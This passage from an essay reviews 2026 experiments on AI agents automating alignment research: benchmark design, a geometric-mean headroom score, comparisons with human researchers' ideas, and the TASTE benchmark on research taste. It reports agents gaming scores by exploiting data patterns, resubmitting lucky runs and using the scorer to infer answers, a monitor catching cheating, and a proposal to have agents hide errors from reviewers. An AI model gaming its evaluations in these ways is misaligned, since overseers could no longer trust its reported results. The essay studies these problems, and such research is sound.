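The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. They exploited accidental patterns in the data, kept the results of lucky runs and used the scoring system to work out correct answers. The researchers had not predicted these tricks. They disqualified the entries they caught, but when they closed one loophole the agents found others. Some of this could have been expected from EURISKO, which won a war game through loopholes in its rules. Wen and colleagues report that some tricks also worked on the test data meant to expose them, so they recommend trying each method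 on entirely new datasets.

### Ten failures and several benchmarks

The August study used a score that was harder to game. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, had agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 look for training methods that would correct ten faults in small open models. For each fault they chose three to five benchmarks from different sources. On each benchmark *b*, they measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect score the method had closed:

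$$\mathrm{closed}(b)=\frac{\mathrm{score}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}{\mathrm{optimum}_b-\mathrm{baseline}_b}$$

They call this gap the headroom. The overall score is the geometric mean of the *n* results:

$$\left(\prod_{b=1}^{n}\mathrm{closed}(b)\right)^{1/n}$$

A method that closes 0.9 of the gap on two benchmarks and 0.1 on a third has an ordinary average of 0.63 but a geometric mean of 0.43. If it makes no progress on the third, its overall score is zero. An agent therefore gains little by doing well on one benchmark and neglecting the others.

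A run began with four agents searching the literature and writing a shared survey of earlier methods. Five research agents then worked in parallel. In each round, an agent read the survey and the other agents' results, searched the web, chose a method and described it in a short paper before seeing how it performed. After a monitoring model approved the code, the agent trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result, and the agent shared it with the others. Agents started each round in a fresh session and relied on notes from earlier ones. The run ended after 48 hours, or sooner if progress stopped.

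The agents could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on benchmark questions. The researchers also rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions.

| Failure | What the model does wrong | Headroom closed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a flawed measure of the goal | 96% |
| Deception | Says what it knows to be false when under pressure | 82% |
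| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in material it is processing | 79% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% |
| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group affect what it writes | 60% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions for needless advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% |
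| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives up the truth to agree with the user | 26% |

For each failure, Chen and colleagues kept one additional benchmark hidden from the agents. The top-scoring method beat the untrained model on all ten hidden benchmarks, and the improvements carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The trained models also did better than the untrained ones in almost every comparison on Petri, an automated audit that simulates situations designed to provoke misbehaviour. Petri is the cleanest of these tests because the researchers did not use it to choose anything, whereas they had used the hidden benchmarks to choose which methods to audit. When agents optimised a single benchmark, their improvements did not generalise.

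One would expect this result from the successes of MYCIN, R1 and Meta-DENDRAL. Each failure had a narrow definition, people had already built several ways to measure it, and an agent soon learned whether its idea had worked.

A monitor still found the agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these attempts, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result. The rate covers only the cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to hide it.

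In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. It closed 65% of the gap on Petri in about 60 hours, using around 2,400 examples. The released Opus 4.8, which had gone through Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. This suggests that agents can help align their successors, but Sonnet 5 was optimising the Petri score directly, while Anthropic's training presumably had to deal with many problems besides these ten.

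### Thirty ideas from researchers

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with at least a year of experience in technical AI safety and an average of two and a half years. All had written a paper on at least one of the ten failures. Each had up to eight hours to develop an idea, and the ideas covered seven of the failures. The study's team implemented every idea, used it to train the model three times and scored the results the same way as the agents' methods.

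The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. On social bias, power seeking and reward hacking, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero.

Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers had to submit their ideas without seeing any results and could not revise them. The agents tried roughly 150 methods for each failure and learned from every one, while the researchers submitted at most seven ideas per failure. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 noisy scores. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied randomly with a standard deviation of three points, the highest score would be about eight points too high on average. Noise that large could not explain the agents' lead on the three failures where the human ideas earned nothing,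 but it makes the exact margins unreliable.

The human ideas may also have done badly because the 28 researchers never saw their methods fail. In past knowledge elicitation, experts often supplied missing knowledge after seeing a mistake. The comparison therefore measured what the researchers could write down in advance, and it provides little evidence about what they would have contributed to a working project.

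Agents that started from a human idea reached scores similar to those of agents that chose their own direction. Chen and colleagues launched 30 runs of each kind. In the first kind, each run began from one researcher's idea, which the agents had to implement faithfully before they could improve it or abandon it for an approach that clearly worked better. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

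The agents still depended heavily on published human ideas, and every run began with a survey of papers that people had written. On sycophancy, 98% of the agents' methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from an earlier paper. On power seeking, 95% used some form of preference tuning. When the researchers left out the survey in a run on sycophancy, the best score fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, although they made only one run with the survey and one without.

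The experiment therefore shows that one more written idea from an experienced researcher added little to what the field had already published. This is only weak evidence against the view that researchers know a lot that is not in their papers, because a written proposal would leave out most tacit knowledge, and on a task like this an agent can learn by trial and error what a researcher knows from experience.

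The agents could also move away from the usual methods when they had to. In two extra runs, a language model rejected any method it classified as not novel enough. The winning methods from these runs got higher novelty ratings than the researchers' ideas and did at least as well on the benchmarks as the winning methods from ordinary runs. In the Petri audit, the novel method for power seeking did much better, but the one for sycophancy did worse.

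### Choosing what to measure

People chose all the measures in these two studies. In one version of the August paper, Chen and colleagues write that an "objective benchmark" determines whether a fix works. In the other, they call the benchmarks "pre-specified", which is more accurate because selecting them required human judgement.

*Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026), which Meta published on October 30, tested whether an agent could also build the benchmark. An agent based on Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 had to write ten tasks that were valid but difficult for AI research agents. It revised them over ten rounds, using the scores of models that attempted them and criticism from automated judges. In one of the benchmarks, the task was to judge whether a paper's authors had answered a reviewer's objection. The table compares this benchmark with one that the agent made without direction.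 Lower scores mean harder tasks.

| Human direction | Muse Spark | Muse Glimmer | Nemotron | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None; the agent chose the subject | 90 | 84 | 80 | 98.0 |
| A one-sentence description | 84.4 | 83.7 | 81 | 83.1 |
| Detailed instructions and selected sources | 43.5 | 51.2 | 39.1 | 65.9 |

Without direction, the agent produced tasks that the models could already do. Detailed direction made the tasks much harder, including for Nemotron and Claude Opus 5, whose results the agent never saw. The effect was smaller on a benchmark about avoiding research ideas that had already failed, where detailed direction lowered Opus 5's score only from 90.7 to 84.4.

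Li and colleagues made only one run without human direction. The detailed instructions also came with a selected set of sources, so either the instructions or the sources could have made the difference. A hard benchmark is not necessarily useful, and the judges that checked this one's quality were copies of the model that wrote it. They did catch real faults, such as a draft in which files meant to contain neutral evidence revealed the answers.

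Human ideas made no difference in August, but detailed human direction helped in October. The most likely explanation is that the August agents already had a definition of success, while the October agent had to decide what was worth measuring, which Cotton-Barratt classes as conceptual work. Meta-DENDRAL had a similar limit because it relied on chemists to choose its features.

Agents can sometimes choose their own measure. The alignment team at Arcadia Impact has been studying the logs of its own automated research, and *automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes a run in which the agents immediately reached the maximum assigned score, which nobody had intended. They spent the remaining time designing new measures and improving their results on them, and eventually produced a correct and useful result. In another run, a researcher who knew the task well failed to notice that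 one agent had spent some of its time gaming the score. These two cases do not show how often either thing happens.

### Judging research proposals

Research taste is difficult to test because researchers cannot carry out every proposal to find out which was best. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) used experienced researchers' preferences as the standard. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety experiments, based on questions behind real projects. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four scoring each one. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

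The benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals. In each pair, one researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart and felt strongly confident about both after the discussion. A model has to predict which proposal the researcher preferred. Guessing would score 50%. The models scored from about 41% to 60%, and Claude Fable 5 scored highest. Baig and colleagues estimate that experienced researchers would score 77%.

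Even the best model's result is less impressive than it looks, because if the preferences of all 19 models were unrelated to the researchers' and to one another's, the highest-scoring model would still score about 60% on average. There is some evidence that Fable 5 was not just lucky, since its score rose from 48% to 60% as it reasoned for longer and improved by a similar amount when it scored proposals one at a time.

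Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with taste. Reversing the order of two proposals changed the models' predictions by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered its original question, despite instructions not to focus on this. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same question.

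Examples of the researchers' preferences helped some models but not others. The models' explanations suggested they were using the examples to find shortcuts, such as which techniques a researcher liked. Rule-induction programs such as Expert-Ease had the same weakness.

The researchers often disagreed with each other too. Before the discussions, their preferences matched those of other researchers only 53% of the time. Agreement was 68% for strongly confident judgements made after discussion, and 83% when the scores also differed by at least two points, but fewer than 20 pairs written for the same question met that last condition. The 77% estimate comes from the benchmark's own pairs, most of which combine proposals written for different questions. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so Baig and colleagues compared one person's score for the first with a score for the second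 that could come from someone else. They think this slightly underestimates agreement. Still, the estimate applies to fairly clear cases, because the selection had removed most of the close ones.

Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of disagreements, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. Discussion can correct such mistakes. But 23% of disagreements came from different expectations, for instance about how future AI would behave, and 21% came from giving different weight to importance, novelty and feasibility. The researchers had no result that would settle these disagreements.

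Nobody carried out the proposals either, so the 77% measures how often researchers agree, not how often they are right. A model that noticed a flaw they had all missed would score lower for it. The maize experts of 1917 agreed closely on which ears were best, yet their ratings hardly predicted the harvest. Researchers' preferences are a reasonable standard for a tool that gives them the kind of feedback a colleague would, which is one use Baig and colleagues have in mind, but they cannot show whether a model would choose better research.

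Knowledge engineers would probably not be surprised that models failed to learn a judgement that experts find hard to explain. But the experts also agreed little with each other, so in many cases there may have been no consistent judgement to learn. Claude Opus 4.8 did no better than chance on TASTE, but this did not stop agents built on it from beating the researchers' ideas in the August study. The agents did not have to recognise the best idea in advance, because they could try 150 ideas and keep the one with the highest score.

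### Guessing the rest of a paper

Another way to test research judgement is to hide part of a finished paper. One group, which posted its results on an alignment forum in 2026, kept only the main finding from each of four recent alignment papers. Models then had up to 64 attempts to guess which further experiments the authors had run. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each proposal matched one of the hidden experiments.

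The results varied more between papers than between models. Together, the models found all eight hidden experiments in one paper but only two of seven in another, which was about models that misbehave only when a prompt contains certain cues. The five missed experiments connected this problem with a separate training technique. Even when shown one of the five, the models seldom found any of the others. Stronger models had no clear advantage, and with 64 attempts Claude Sonnet 4.6 equalled or beat Fable 5 on every paper.

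A model could also do well by remembering a paper. To check for this, the group asked the models whether they recognised the papers, and reported that two models had memorised one of them. A commenter pointed out that one of the two, Claude Haiku 4.5, was released before that paper, so its claim to recognise it was apparently false.

The group accepted the correction and asked the models for the authors' names. Some models named most of one paper's authors, probably because the same people had written a well-known earlier paper. The commenter suggested giving a model the title and authors, asking for every detail it remembered, and comparing its answers with those of a model too old to have seen the paper. Both the group and the commenter doubted that memorisation had affected the results. The commenter was more worried that the group had used few papers and small samples, and that its prompts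 might not have brought out the models' full ability.

The commenter also doubted that most papers follow such a predictable plan. Many proposals that earned no credit were reasonable experiments that the authors had not run. Like TASTE, the test gives credit for agreeing with particular people. The pattern is consistent with imitation, since a model trained on many papers should propose the standard checks and miss a connection that few people would make. But other researchers might have missed it too, and none took the test for comparison.

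### Work that experiments can check

Carlsmith's 2025 essay on automating alignment research draws a distinction that accounts for much of this pattern. People can check empirical research against experiments, and sometimes against formal proofs, whereas they can evaluate conceptual research only by thinking and arguing about it. His examples of conceptual research include theories about threats that nobody can yet test and overall plans for making a system safe. Einstein's theory of relativity does not count as conceptual research in this sense, even though it was a great conceptual advance, because scientists could test its predictions.

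Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating empirical alignment research, because people have a good record of judging ordinary science and companies have strong reasons to automate similar work in other fields. He thinks automated empirical researchers could then help with conceptual work, for example by running many experiments on how to supervise AI when people cannot easily judge its answers.

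One commenter objected that ordinary science also depends on conceptual thinking. The commenter had found two figures, about 1 and 10 milliseconds, for how long the body takes to reabsorb certain chemical signals between nerve cells. Repeating the experiments would only have confirmed both figures. The commenter attributed the difference to one method not measuring what its users thought it did. Carlsmith replied that experiments could probably test this explanation once someone had suggested it. The commenter answered that people can often verify a flaw that an AI reports, but cannot verify its claim that a paper has no such flaw.

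The August study is vulnerable to the same problem. An experiment can show that a method improves the score on a deception benchmark, but someone has to notice if the benchmark no longer measures deception. MYCIN gave no warning when its rules did not suit a cholera patient, and an automated researcher might likewise fail to detect that its benchmark had stopped working.

### Mistakes that reviewers miss

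Bowkis and colleagues are less hopeful than Carlsmith. They point out that some fuzzy tasks are easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a picture of a bus, even though they may be unable to define exactly what makes it one. The danger comes from tasks on which human judgement is consistently wrong. Most nineteenth-century physicists, for instance, believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether, until later experiments and Einstein's theory corrected them. Alignment researchers may not be able to correct a mistake if it leads a company to release a dangerous system.

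Bowkis and colleagues expect such mistakes to be harder to find in automated research than in human research. Training on reviewers' feedback removes the errors that reviewers notice but leaves the ones they miss. Agents also make mistakes that people are unlikely to make or look for, such as giving a file a name that reveals to the model that it is being tested. Reviewers would have more work to check and less time for each piece. Agents with the same training would also tend to make the same mistakes.

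Reviewers could reach the wrong conclusion even if every paper were sound. If ten independent papers each halved the odds that a new model is secretly pursuing its own goals, they would bring the probability from 50% down to about 0.1%. But if all ten relied on the same assumption about how models behave, and there were a 10% chance that the assumption was false and the papers provided no evidence, the probability would be about 5%, roughly fifty times as high.

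MYCIN's engineers could limit this kind of double counting because they had written the rules and knew which ones overlapped. If automated researchers wrote thousands of papers, people might not know which assumptions the papers shared.

The experiments of 2026 did not test how well agents handle this kind of judgement. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing this with the notes, code and other records of a finished project too recent for the model to have learned about. Agents would take over partway through, and researchers would compare their progress with that of the people who did the original work. Since the outcome is known, the test would not have to rely on anyone's preferences. In another proposed test, one team would prompt an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers while a second team used AI to look for them. This would show which errors get past reviewers, but only among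 those the first team thought to hide.
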